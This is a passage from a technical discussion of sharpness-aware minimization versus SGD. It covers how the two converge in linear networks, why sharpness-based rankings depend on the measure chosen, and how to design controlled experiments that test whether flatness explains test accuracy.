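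Moon and colleagues prove that, for the usual form of SAM, if the loss goes to zero and the direction settles, the direction is the same as that of gradient descent. But before then, the network can rely on small features first and shift gradually to large ones. Real training stops after finitely many steps, so the trained network may still prefer small features.

Sharpness does not reflect this difference, because under the logistic loss the curvature falls to zero as the predictions become more confident, whichever feature the model uses. The analysis covers only linear networks and mostly one example, although Moon and colleagues also report experiments on real data that agree with it. It may explain why SAM helped in Wen, Li and Ma's third situation, but nobody has shown that this mechanism was at work there.

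### Scoring both methods by sharpness

Ranking SAM and SGD by λ_max favours full-batch SAM by design, since its drift targets this eigenvalue. In the experiments of the earlier section on Hessian penalties, two-sided weight noise did better than SAM on the trace. The choice of measure can therefore decide which method ranks first, regardless of how well the networks predict new data.

The score needs controls even when it is used only to describe curvature. With cross-entropy, a network that has trained longer can look flatter because its predictions are more confident, so the runs should stop at the same training loss, as they did in the experiments by Matveev and colleagues. Weight decay and normalisation layers change the scale of the weights, so they should be the same in both runs, or the measure should ignore scale.

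Testing whether flatness is the reason for better accuracy requires changing sharpness and accuracy separately. One design would raise the step size of SGD until its λ_max matched SAM's, then compare test accuracy. If SAM still did better, its advantage would have to come from something other than λ_max. In a related test on SGD alone, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton raised the step size and batch size together, which changed λ_max but not test accuracy.
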